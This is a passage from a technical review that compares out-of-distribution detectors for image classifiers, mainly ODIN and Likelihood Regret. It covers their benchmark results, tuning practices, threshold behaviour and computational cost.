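$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ means "x is in-distribution". For a foreign image, both the numerator and the denominator might be small, say 0.09 and 0.1. Their ratio is still 0.9, so the classifier looks confident. Hsu and colleagues give the network a last layer with the same structure. Each logit is a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$, where $h_i$ measures how similar the image's features are to class i and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the image. In effect g is a temperature that the network learns and that differs from image to image. The detector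 then ignores g and uses the largest $h_i$ as its score.

The method doesn't guarantee that $h_i$ and g behave like the two probabilities, as the paper acknowledges, but the results are good. The version that measures similarity by the angle between feature vectors had an AUROC of at least 0.983 on every OOD set with CIFAR-10 and at least 0.953 with CIFAR-100. However, the classifier has to be trained with the new layer, so the method loses ODIN's main convenience of working on an already trained classifier. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

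### Tests with a third set of images

A less drastic remedy is to allow OOD images for tuning but require that they come from a different collection than the test images. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, built the OD-test benchmark on this principle. Each experiment uses one collection of in-distribution images, a second collection for choosing the detector's settings and threshold, and a third that supplies the OOD images for the test. The score is accuracy on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, so guessing gives 50%.

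Shafaei and colleagues showed why the third collection matters with a simple control, a network trained directly to separate the first collection from the second. The network was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the foreign images came from the third.

One independent re-test ran 308 experiments for each method, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) as familiar sets. ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. On small greyscale images, a classifier based on the distance to the nearest training images did as well or better. ODIN's accuracy also depended on the number of classes. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which raises the number of classes from 10 to 100, lowered the accuracy of most methods about as much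 as moving to larger images.

These accuracies look poor next to the AUROCs above 0.98 in the original paper, but accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, which was set using a different kind of foreign image from the one in the test. This is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance which foreign images will appear.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, went back to AUROC but standardized everything else, using one architecture, a 34-layer ResNet, and 16 pairs of familiar and foreign sets built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and STL-10. They compared ODIN with the baseline and two distance-based scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. Pairwise OOD detection (POD), their own proposal, averages the squared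 distances to stored examples of each class. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which ODIN had the higher AUROC.

| Training data | OOD images for tuning | ODIN beats baseline | ODIN beats Mahalanobis | ODIN beats POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | No | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All | Yes | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | Yes | 16 | 10 | 16 |

With full training data, ODIN beats the baseline on 14 pairs whether or not it has OOD images to tune on. This is the best evidence that its advantage does not depend on the disputed tuning. But the counts don't measure how large the wins were, and the CIFAR-10 results of Hsu and colleagues show that a different network or rule for the step size can reverse them.

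Whether ODIN outperforms the Mahalanobis score depends mostly on the amount of training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of features varies together. The Mahalanobis score requires an estimate of this matrix, which takes many images, while ODIN does not.

They also constructed two small examples with points in a plane to show that neither family of scores is always better. In the first, the foreign points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is very confident about them, so the baseline gets an AUROC of 0 while a distance score gets 1. In the second, the foreign points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray familiar points lie close to them. The baseline gets 1 and the distance score gets 0.325.

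ODIN would do no better than the baseline in a case like the first. A classifier with two classes has only one gap between logits, so changing the temperature cannot change the ranking of inputs. If the classifier is also linear, the gradient of that gap has the same size everywhere, so the perturbation adds the same amount to every input's gap. ODIN then ranks all inputs as the baseline does. It can outperform the baseline only if there are more than two classes or the gradients vary between images.

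### Resized pictures and differences in style

The images in the original tests raise a separate doubt. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CSI* that the commonly used resized LSUN and ImageNet images contain artefacts from a faulty resizing step, so a detector can separate them from CIFAR-10 using simple pixel statistics, without recognising what they show. The team made new versions with the resizing corrected, intended as a harder test.

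The resizing artefacts weaken ODIN's original results on resized LSUN, resized Tiny ImageNet and perhaps iSUN, because a detector may have reacted to them instead of the images' content. They don't show that ODIN's lead over the baseline came from the artefacts, since both methods were tested on the same images. They also can't explain ODIN's results on the cropped images, which weren't shrunk. Likelihood Regret seems to have gained little from such artefacts, since it did poorly on resized LSUN.

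Hsu and colleagues tested more directly what kind of difference ODIN detects. They used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, infographics and quick line drawings of the same 345 classes of object. They trained a ResNet on photographs of the first 173 classes and treated all other images as OOD. The table shows AUROC, with ODIN's step size again chosen without OOD images.

| Foreign images | Baseline | ODIN |
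|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 0.751 | 0.699 |
| Sketches, familiar classes | 0.755 | 0.807 |
| Sketches, new classes | 0.818 | 0.857 |
| Infographics, familiar classes | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| Infographics, new classes | 0.821 | 0.853 |
| Line drawings, familiar classes | 0.788 | 0.964 |
| Line drawings, new classes | 0.805 | 0.969 |

ODIN improved on the baseline whenever the picture's style changed, and by far the most for line drawings, which look least like photographs. When only the class was new, it did worse. Generalized ODIN had the same weakness, scoring 0.698. ODIN seems mainly to detect images that look unfamiliar, and the original tests contained many of those.

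Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose. A user may want the classifier to label a sketch of a dog as a dog. Zhang and colleagues also test "full-spectrum" detection, in which altered pictures of familiar classes count as in-distribution, and found that all current methods have serious trouble with it. Under that definition, ODIN's detections of line drawings of familiar classes would count as false alarms.

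### Where ODIN stands now

Current benchmarks make the same distinction in a simpler form. Zhang and colleagues divide OOD images into "near" and "far" sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, and the far sets are digits, textures and scenes. Neither group includes the disputed resized LSUN and iSUN images. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with the CIFAR classes, and set aside 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning. Researchers can therefore tune detectors on OOD images, but never on images of a class that appears in the test.

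Their general finding is that no method wins on every dataset. The most informative figures for ODIN come from *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which follows this benchmark's setup using a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The far sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The near set is NINCO, which people checked by hand to make sure it contains no ImageNet classes.

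| Score | Far sets, average AUROC | NINCO, AUROC | Far sets, average FPR (%) | NINCO, FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.853 | 0.800 | 51.5 | 56.9 |
| ODIN | 0.888 | 0.778 | 44.0 | 68.1 |
| Energy | 0.899 | 0.797 | 38.4 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.616 | 0.624 | 62.9 | 78.8 |

On this much larger dataset, as on DomainNet, ODIN does better than the baseline on the far sets and worse on the near one. Most of the gain on the far sets comes from Textures, where the AUROC rises from 0.801 to 0.891. On OpenImage-O, the two methods are practically equal.

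The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits, so it needs neither a perturbation nor a gradient. It still beats ODIN on both averages in the table, and ODIN has the higher AUROC only on Textures. A user with a trained ImageNet classifier would have little reason to choose ODIN over the energy score.

*BootOOD* (2025), which proposes training detectors on synthetic foreign examples, lists AUROCs for a smaller version of the task with 200 ImageNet classes. ODIN gets 0.803 on near sets and 0.917 on far ones, while the Mahalanobis score gets 0.619 and 0.747. Tajwar and colleagues found the reverse with full training data on small images, so the ranking doesn't carry over from CIFAR to ImageNet.

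Results also depend on the network. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) tested ODIN on many ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 images from 200 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, chosen to look similar to images from those 1,000. ODIN's best AUROC was 0.822, with a ResNet-152, a temperature of 100 and a step of 0.0024. The lowest FPR, 76.9%, came from a different network with a temperature of 1000 and no perturbation. ODIN beat the baseline's best AUROC, but these are the best results of a search that used the ImageNet-O images, so the objection about tuning fully applies.

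In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors, including ODIN, on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They tuned ODIN on separate validation images, choosing from four temperatures and two step sizes. Average AUROC across all detectors rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard training recipe, and then declined slightly. Recipes that raise accuracy further, for example by blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the top logits, so those of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap more.

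These training recipes hurt scores based on the network's output more than scores based on distances between features. ODIN belongs to the first group. At a high temperature, its score depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, the kind of quantity that such training compresses. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that no detector is best for all training methods. ODIN's published settings may therefore not work on a modern network.

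Researchers have also begun to leave ODIN out of comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores but not ODIN. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, two close relatives of ODIN, the energy score and the plain maximum logit, were among the best for near sets. Scores based on the geometry of the features did best when the foreign images were less similar to the training images. On vision transformers, a newer architecture, the best scores for most foreign sets measured how badly a simplified model of the features reconstructs an image. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that methods that change the training typically beat those that, like ODIN, use a finished network as it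 is.

Near images remain hard for every method. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds its foreign set from pictures inside ImageNet's own validation set. Across 21 detectors and all the classifiers tested, the lowest FPR at 95% TPR was 64.4%. The classifier that did best on other foreign sets had an average FPR of 21.2% on those and 65.0% on this one. Other detectors therefore share part of ODIN's weakness on near images, but ODIN also falls behind the simpler scores on NINCO.

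### Likelihood Regret and other uses of likelihood

Most of these comparisons leave out Likelihood Regret. OD-test predates it, and it is not among the 21 detectors tested by Krumpl and colleagues or the 22 tested by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. The reason is largely practical, since these benchmarks test scores that use a trained classifier, whereas Likelihood Regret needs a separate VAE. Burapacheep and Li likewise treat detectors based on generative models separately, because such models cannot classify.

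The re-tests did cover related methods, with mostly discouraging results. In OD-test, the likelihood from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, was less accurate than guessing in some settings. An ordinary auto-encoder that flags poorly reconstructed images was more accurate on every familiar set and almost perfect on MNIST, but it too failed on complex photographs. Shafaei and colleagues also found that searching for nearest neighbours among a VAE's codes worked less well than comparing raw pixels. This suggests that the codes hold little information about whether a photograph is familiar, but it is not direct evidence against Likelihood Regret, which measures the encoder's error rather than the code's position.

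Srivastava and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a model from the same family as Glow, on Tiny ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels. Its likelihood detected ImageNet-O pictures with an AUROC of about 0.78. Two modifications that other researchers had proposed to fix the failures of likelihood lowered the AUROC to 0.74 and 0.70, even though both used foreign images in training. A fix that works on the usual small datasets may not work elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about Likelihood Regret too, since its own tests used only small images.

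Likelihood has done better when researchers apply it to a network's features instead of pixels. Burapacheep and Li train a classifier so that its feature vectors z all have length 1 and cluster around one direction $\mu_j$ for each of the C classes. Their score is

$$S(z) = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp\!\left(\mu_j^{\top} z / \tau\right)$$

where τ is a temperature. If the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, and all classes are equally common, this score equals τ times the log density of z plus a constant. It therefore ranks images exactly as their likelihood in feature space does. They report better results than ASH, a leading detector that prunes and rescales a network's activations, on both near and far sets.

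Similarly, the Mahalanobis score is, up to a constant and a factor, the log density of the features under a bell curve centred on the nearest class average. Its results depend heavily on the features. It failed on the ResNet-50 in the table above, but in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* a score from this family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier, including two that add a single trained layer to a frozen, pre-trained encoder. On ImageNet, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the score was the best detector in 34% of their cases when the features were rescaled to a common length, and in 6% without rescaling.

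These methods avoid the problem that led to Likelihood Regret, because a network's features leave out much of the pixel detail that gives images of house numbers a high likelihood. But both scores use class labels, either to train the classifier or to compute the class averages, so they are alternatives to ODIN more than to Likelihood Regret, which needs no labels.

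## The accuracy gap on shared input sets

No published study seems to run ODIN and Likelihood Regret on the same images with the same training data, so a comparison has to match results from separate experiments. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on LSUN, CIFAR-100 and noise, but not on the two standard pairs for generative models, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) later ran ODIN on both pairs to compare it with their own score in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) ran it on SVHN and other sets in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, to show what the usual accuracy measures leave out.

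### The results side by side

In the table, the first set of each pair is the in-distribution one. All the Likelihood Regret figures are for the encoder variant and come from Xiao and colleagues, who used a small VAE and did not use OOD images for tuning. The CIFAR-100 figure is from their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers.

| Pair | ODIN, AUROC | Source and network for ODIN | OOD images used to tune ODIN | Likelihood Regret, AUROC | Lead |
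|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.752 | Ren and colleagues, LeNet | notMNIST | 0.988 | Likelihood Regret, 0.236 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.899 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, DenseNet | Not stated | 0.875 | ODIN, 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.938 | Ren and colleagues, ResNet-20 | Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.875 | ODIN, 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (resize) | 0.870 to 0.992 | Liang and colleagues, three networks | LSUN | 0.691 | ODIN, 0.179 to 0.301 |
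| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | Liang and colleagues, DenseNet | Probably CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | ODIN, 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 / uniform noise | 0.992 to 1.000 | Liang and colleagues, three networks | Uniform noise | 0.994 | None |

Neither method is more accurate on every input set. Likelihood Regret is much more accurate than ODIN when the in-distribution images are clothing and the out-of-distribution images are digits. ODIN is much more accurate when both sets are photographs, and slightly more accurate on house numbers. The two are equally accurate on noise.

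ODIN's lowest figure for LSUN, 0.870, comes from a 40-layer Wide ResNet that labels 95.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The DenseNet labels slightly fewer correctly, 95.2%, but has the highest figure for LSUN, so classification accuracy does not explain the range. Even the lowest figure is well above Likelihood Regret's 0.691. Hsu and colleagues measured 0.929 for ODIN on LSUN without using OOD images for tuning, so its lead does not depend on them.

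### Why ODIN does badly on digits

Ren and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, which labelled 92.3% of the Fashion-MNIST test images correctly. They chose ODIN's temperature and step size on notMNIST, a collection of letters, so the tuning never used the digits. ODIN's AUROC averaged 0.752 over ten training runs, barely above the maximum-softmax baseline's 0.734, and it varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.069. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list the same 0.752 but copied it from Ren and colleagues, so it isn't a second measurement.

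At a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, the false positive rate (FPR) was 43.2% for ODIN and 2% for Likelihood Regret. Neither paper says which images count as positive, but the choice cannot reverse the order. Under either choice, Likelihood Regret's AUROC of 0.988 implies an FPR of at most 6% at 80% TPR, and ODIN's AUROC of 0.752 implies an FPR of at least 6%.

One possible explanation is that digits look like clothing to the classifier. A "1", for example, is a narrow upright shape, like a pair of trousers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, such as by checking which classes the digits are assigned to and how large their logits are.

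In the same experiment, the Mahalanobis score, computed from activations in the classifier's last layer, reached 0.942 on the same images. Those activations must therefore differ between digits and clothing in a way that ODIN's score largely misses. Averaging the predictions of 20 separately trained classifiers gave 0.857, which suggests that ODIN does poorly partly because it relies on a single network.

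*The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (2020) gives similar evidence, comparing several detectors by their FPR at 95% TPR. The Mahalanobis score was the best with Fashion-MNIST as the in-distribution set and MNIST as the out-of-distribution set, while ODIN was the best when the sets were swapped. In the swapped test, ODIN's results also varied less than the other detectors' when the network was trained with different optimizers. ODIN can therefore tell the two datasets apart, but much better when MNIST is the in-distribution set.

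Two other explanations are possible. The settings chosen on letters may not suit digits, and a LeNet may be too weak a classifier. Running ODIN with a DenseNet trained on Fashion-MNIST would test the second explanation.

Likelihood Regret's success on this pair is easier to explain. The VAE's plain likelihood has an AUROC of only 0.201 because digits get a higher bound than clothing. Subtracting the original bound should help in this situation. Ren and colleagues traced a similar failure in PixelCNN++ to the black background. An image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and digit images have more black pixels than clothing images.

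Xiao and colleagues also compared the VAE's reconstructions before and after the refit. The reconstructions of some digits visibly improved, while those from the CIFAR-10 model showed no obvious change. We would expect this difference if the encoder makes larger errors on digits, but a few example images are weak evidence.

### House numbers are close to a tie

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Ren and colleagues used a ResNet-20 with a test accuracy of 91.1% and tuned ODIN on CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale. ODIN's average AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.910 for the baseline. They report 0.091 in brackets beside ODIN's average and call it a standard error, but ten values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.938 cannot have a standard error above about 0.08. The figure is presumably the standard deviation between runs.

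Even as a standard deviation, 0.091 is large. Nine runs at 0.967 and one at 0.679 would produce this mean and spread, so ODIN probably worked well in most runs and badly in one or two. The tuning may have caused the bad runs. The candidate step sizes rose by factors of ten up to 0.1, about 70 times ODIN's usual step, and tuning on the grey photographs may sometimes have selected a step that was wrong for house numbers. This is a guess, because Ren and colleagues do not report which settings they selected.

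Likelihood Regret's AUROC on SVHN also depends on the model, ranging from 0.790 to 0.875 across VAEs of different sizes. ODIN's lead of 0.024 to 0.063 is smaller than the variation within either method, so this comparison gives no good reason to prefer either method.

### Do labels explain the gap on photographs?

Xiao and colleagues attribute their weak result on LSUN to similar textures and the lack of class labels, but do not test this explanation.

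Likelihood Regret's weakness on LSUN is not specific to one VAE. Varying β, the weight of the KL term in training, from 0.1 to 10 kept the AUROC between 0.645 and 0.657. None of the altered VAE sizes raised it above the original 0.691 either. None of these models used labels, so the experiments cannot show whether labels would have helped.

The detector of Mahmood and colleagues separates these photographs without using labels. They train a network on CIFAR-10 images to estimate the gradient of the log density with respect to the pixels at ten noise levels. A second model then flags images whose set of ten gradient sizes is unusual. The AUROC was at least 0.999 on both the cropped and the resized LSUN images.

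This detector uses no labels, but it resembles ODIN in where it succeeds and fails. It reached at most 0.826 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The Mahalanobis score uses labels, but its results in the experiments by Ren and colleagues were closer to the pattern of Likelihood Regret, good on digits (0.942) and poor on house numbers (0.728). Access to labels alone therefore does not determine which input sets a detector handles well.

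Differences between the image files may explain part of the gap. Mahmood and colleagues used the files that Liang and colleagues had published, in which the resized images contain artefacts. Xiao and colleagues write that they resized all their datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, so their LSUN images may be different files without those artefacts. That would make their test harder than ODIN's. Artefacts cannot fully explain the gradient detector's accuracy, because it did just as well on the cropped images, which had not been shrunk.

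CIFAR-100 is a cleaner test because its images have the same format as CIFAR-10's and need no resizing. ODIN's lead is largest there, at 0.316. Most of that lead comes from the classifier rather than ODIN's two steps, since the maximum-softmax baseline already reaches 0.890 without them. This fits the idea that learning to separate ten kinds of object also helps to separate them from other kinds. The comparison is still not controlled, because the DenseNet and the VAE differ in much more than their use of labels.

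A better test would use the same architecture for the classifier and the VAE encoder, train both models on CIFAR-10, and run ODIN and Likelihood Regret on the same correctly resized LSUN images. If the gap stayed the same, differences in architecture or image files could not explain it.

### How Havtorn and colleagues group the methods

In their main results table, Havtorn and colleagues list 0.752 for ODIN and 0.988 for Likelihood Regret on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. They took the ODIN score from Ren and colleagues and the Likelihood Regret score from Xiao and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they list Likelihood Regret but not ODIN.

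The table sorts detectors by the prior knowledge they use:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of the OOD data | Likelihood ratio with a background model, input complexity |
| Labels of the in-distribution data | Maximum-softmax baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis score |
| No assumptions specific to OOD data | Likelihood Regret, the score of Havtorn and colleagues |

The Likelihood Regret paper compares its score directly only with others in the last group. This is sensible, since a method that uses labels solves an easier problem. ODIN uses labels, so its lead on photographs is partly due to that extra information. The same advantage makes it more striking that ODIN lost on digits to a method without labels.

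The grouping is imperfect. ODIN's 0.752 also relied on foreign images, since Ren and colleagues tuned it on notMNIST. Havtorn and colleagues' score has a setting k, the number of lower layers whose codes come from the model instead of the encoder. They report the k with the highest AUROC for each test set, and finding that k requires access to the foreign images.

The claim in the accompanying text that the paper's score outperforms all the approaches that use labels is also too strong. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the table lists 0.984 for the paper's score and 0.986 for the Mahalanobis score with a DenseNet. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it lists 0.891 for the paper's score and 0.991 for the Mahalanobis score.

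Copied results can also contain mistakes. Havtorn and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.628 for one ensemble method on SVHN, but Ren and colleagues reported 0.146 for that method on SVHN and 0.628 on bacterial DNA. Mahmood and colleagues put the ODIN result for Fashion-MNIST, 0.752, under a caption that names CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though the number is the same in all three papers.

### What makes the rows unequal

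Besides labels and tuning, the experiments behind each row differ in several ways:

- **Networks.** The classifiers range from a LeNet to a 100-layer DenseNet, while the VAE is small.
- **Image preparation.** Xiao and colleagues enlarged the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32, and they may have resized LSUN differently from Liang and colleagues.
- **Test samples.** Xiao and colleagues drew 5,000 images from each set. Liang and colleagues usually tested on about 9,000 foreign images, and Ren and colleagues used the full MNIST test set.
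- **Training runs.** Ren and colleagues averaged over ten runs. Xiao and colleagues give single figures with no measure of spread.

Sample size matters least, because with 5,000 images from each set, the random choice of images typically changes an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.88 by only about 0.005.

The network and the way researchers set up the detector can matter far more. Ren and colleagues measured 0.728 for the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the score, had reported 0.991, a figure that Havtorn and colleagues list. This difference of 0.263 is larger than Likelihood Regret's lead on digits.

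ODIN's lead on LSUN is therefore more reliable than Likelihood Regret's lead on digits. On LSUN, ODIN's AUROC stayed above 0.69 with every classifier that Liang and colleagues or Hsu and colleagues tested, and Likelihood Regret's stayed below 0.70 with every VAE. On digits, Likelihood Regret also stayed at or above 0.948 for every value of β and every model size, but the only ODIN figure comes from one small classifier, tuned on one set of letters. A stronger classifier might narrow Likelihood Regret's lead considerably.

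### Equal AUROC, different behaviour at one threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use applies only one. Suppose detector A ranks 10% of the foreign images above every familiar image and the other 90% below all of them. Detector B ranks all foreign images above 10% of the familiar ones and below the other 90%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, A accepts 10% of the foreign images and B accepts all of them. At the threshold that accepts 90%, A still accepts 10% of the foreign images, but B accepts none.

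Real detectors show a milder form of this. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Ren and colleagues found almost the same AUROC for ODIN (0.938) and for an average of five ordinary classifiers (0.937), but at 80% TPR the FPR was 8.6% for ODIN and 3.7% for the average.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that benchmarks usually treat each foreign set as a separate task, and that some measures use a different threshold for each one. A user has to choose a single threshold without knowing which foreign images will arrive. They therefore ran ODIN with the same threshold on three foreign sets, using the DenseNet that Liang and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the threshold in two ways, either to flag 5% of the CIFAR-10 images or to make the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test. The table shows the error rates in percent.

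| Threshold | CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 50.9 |
| Equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 17.0 |

ODIN's AUROC was 0.991 on Tiny ImageNet, 0.979 on LSUN and 0.899 on SVHN. Despite an AUROC of 0.899, it missed half of the SVHN images at the stricter threshold. The Tiny ImageNet results match those Liang and colleagues reported for cropped images, so the LSUN images were probably crops too.

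The lower row of the table allows a rough comparison with Likelihood Regret at a similar rate of false alarms. Xiao and colleagues report an FPR of 18% on SVHN at 80% TPR. Depending on which images they counted as positive, Likelihood Regret either wrongly flagged 20% of the CIFAR-10 images and missed 18% of the SVHN images, or wrongly flagged 18% and missed 20%. ODIN performed about the same, wrongly flagging 19.6% and missing 17.0%. On LSUN, Likelihood Regret's error rates were 20% and 46%, and again either could be the false alarm rate. ODIN wrongly flagged 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and missed 1.9% of the LSUN images. However, the two methods were probably tested on different versions of the LSUN images.

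At stricter thresholds no such comparison is possible, because Xiao and colleagues report error rates only at 80% TPR. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that takes the threshold into account. They plot the share of familiar images wrongly flagged and the share of foreign images missed against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{\mathrm{AUFPR} + \mathrm{AUFNR}}{2}$$

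A low AUTC means that familiar and foreign images get clearly separated scores, so a wide range of thresholds works. But AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1 and changes when the scores are rescaled. Likelihood Regret has no upper limit, so its AUTC would depend on how it was rescaled to fit that range. To compare the two methods at fixed thresholds, researchers would have to set each method's threshold using only familiar images, so that both have the same false alarm rate, and then count the foreign images each method misses.

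## Measurements of running time and other costs

In published timings, ODIN takes 3 to 25 milliseconds to score a small image, while Likelihood Regret takes about 400. These figures come from different machines and networks, since nobody seems to have timed the two methods side by side. Counting arithmetic operations gives a fairer comparison, but it predicts running time only roughly.

### Counting operations

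A multiply-add multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, so their number is a common measure of how much computation the network needs.

ODIN runs the classifier forwards, backwards and forwards again. A backward pass can compute gradients for each layer's input and for its weights, and each of the two takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. ODIN needs only the input gradients, so its total is at least three forward passes' worth of arithmetic. Code that also computes the unused weight gradients raises this to four. The first forward pass also gives the image's predicted label, so if the classifier is being run anyway, ODIN adds only two or three forward passes' worth.

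In *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues counted the operations that several detectors use. The Mahalanobis score, which like ODIN perturbs the image using a backward pass, took 4.0 times as many operations as classification alone. Some of these were large matrix multiplications that ODIN doesn't use, so the result is consistent with a factor of three to four for ODIN.

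ODIN's extra computation comes entirely from the input perturbation. With temperature scaling alone, ODIN needs one forward pass and a division. Temperature scaling produced most of ODIN's improvement in the original CIFAR-10 tests, so a user short of computing time could leave out the perturbation and keep most of the benefit, at least on similar images.

Likelihood Regret requires far more computation per image. The encoder variant takes 100 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both encoder and decoder. The latent variant takes 300 steps, but only through the decoder. Both variants also estimate the importance-weighted bound twice, and each estimate runs the decoder once for every sampled code. Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021) used 200 codes in *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* and say they followed Xiao and colleagues.

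Based on the layer sizes that Xiao and colleagues list for their CIFAR-10 VAE, one pass through the encoder takes about 18 million multiply-adds and one pass through the decoder takes about 219 million. The decoder takes more because its last layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The table gives the totals per image, in billions of multiply-adds, assuming that each refitting step samples one code and computes only the gradients it uses.

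| Part of the computation | Encoder variant | Latent variant |
|---|---|---|
| Refit | 49.2 | 131.1 |
| Two estimates of the bound, 200 codes each | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| Total | 136.6 | 218.5 |

The same kind of count gives about 0.29 billion multiply-adds for one forward pass through ODIN's 100-layer DenseNet, so ODIN needs 0.9 to 1.2 billion per image. The encoder variant of Likelihood Regret needs roughly 120 to 160 times as many. This ratio depends heavily on the size of ODIN's classifier. With the 28-layer Wide ResNet, which takes about 5.2 billion multiply-adds per pass, it is only 7 to 9.

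### Refitting many images at once

Graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they process many images in one batch. Normally all the images in a batch pass through the same weights, so the GPU loads each weight once and uses it for every image. ODIN can process images in batches this way because it never changes the classifier's weights and computes a separate pixel gradient for each image.

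The encoder variant loses this advantage after its first step, because each image then has its own version of the encoder. Refitting one shared encoder to the whole batch would change the scores, because the gain for each image would depend on the other images in the batch. Software can process many separate encoders in parallel, but the GPU has to load a full set of encoder weights for each image.

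Memory also limits the encoder variant. For each image, it has to store a copy of about 1.5 million weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. At four bytes per number, that is about 24 megabytes per image, or 24 gigabytes for a batch of 1,000. The latent variant changes only 200 numbers per image, so storing them with their gradients and running averages takes about 3 kilobytes.

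The latent variant is easier to batch because all images share the same fixed decoder weights. A program can add up the bounds of all the images and compute the gradient of the sum. Each image's 200 numbers affect only that image's bound, and Adam updates each number separately, so the result is the same as refitting the images one at a time. This requires the decoder's batch normalization layers to use fixed averages from training, since averages over the current batch would make the images affect one another. The decoder's output takes about 3 megabytes per image, which limits the batch size.

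Batching increases the number of images scored per second but does not shorten the time needed to score each one. The 300 steps must still run in order, because each starts from the result of the previous one.

### Timings of ODIN

In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) argue that input perturbation makes a classifier at least three times slower and at least triples its energy use, based on the number of passes it requires. They measured a slowdown of about 4 times on a GPU and 10 times on a CPU.

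Other timings on small photographs are similar to the GPU result. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) reports averages over 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images of 0.7 milliseconds per image for the maximum-softmax baseline and 3.1 for ODIN, which is 4.4 times as long. *FOOD* (2020) introduced a detector designed for speed, which needs no backward pass and runs about as fast as the baseline. In its timings on five 34-layer ResNets, Generalized ODIN and the Mahalanobis score were both more than four times slower than this detector.

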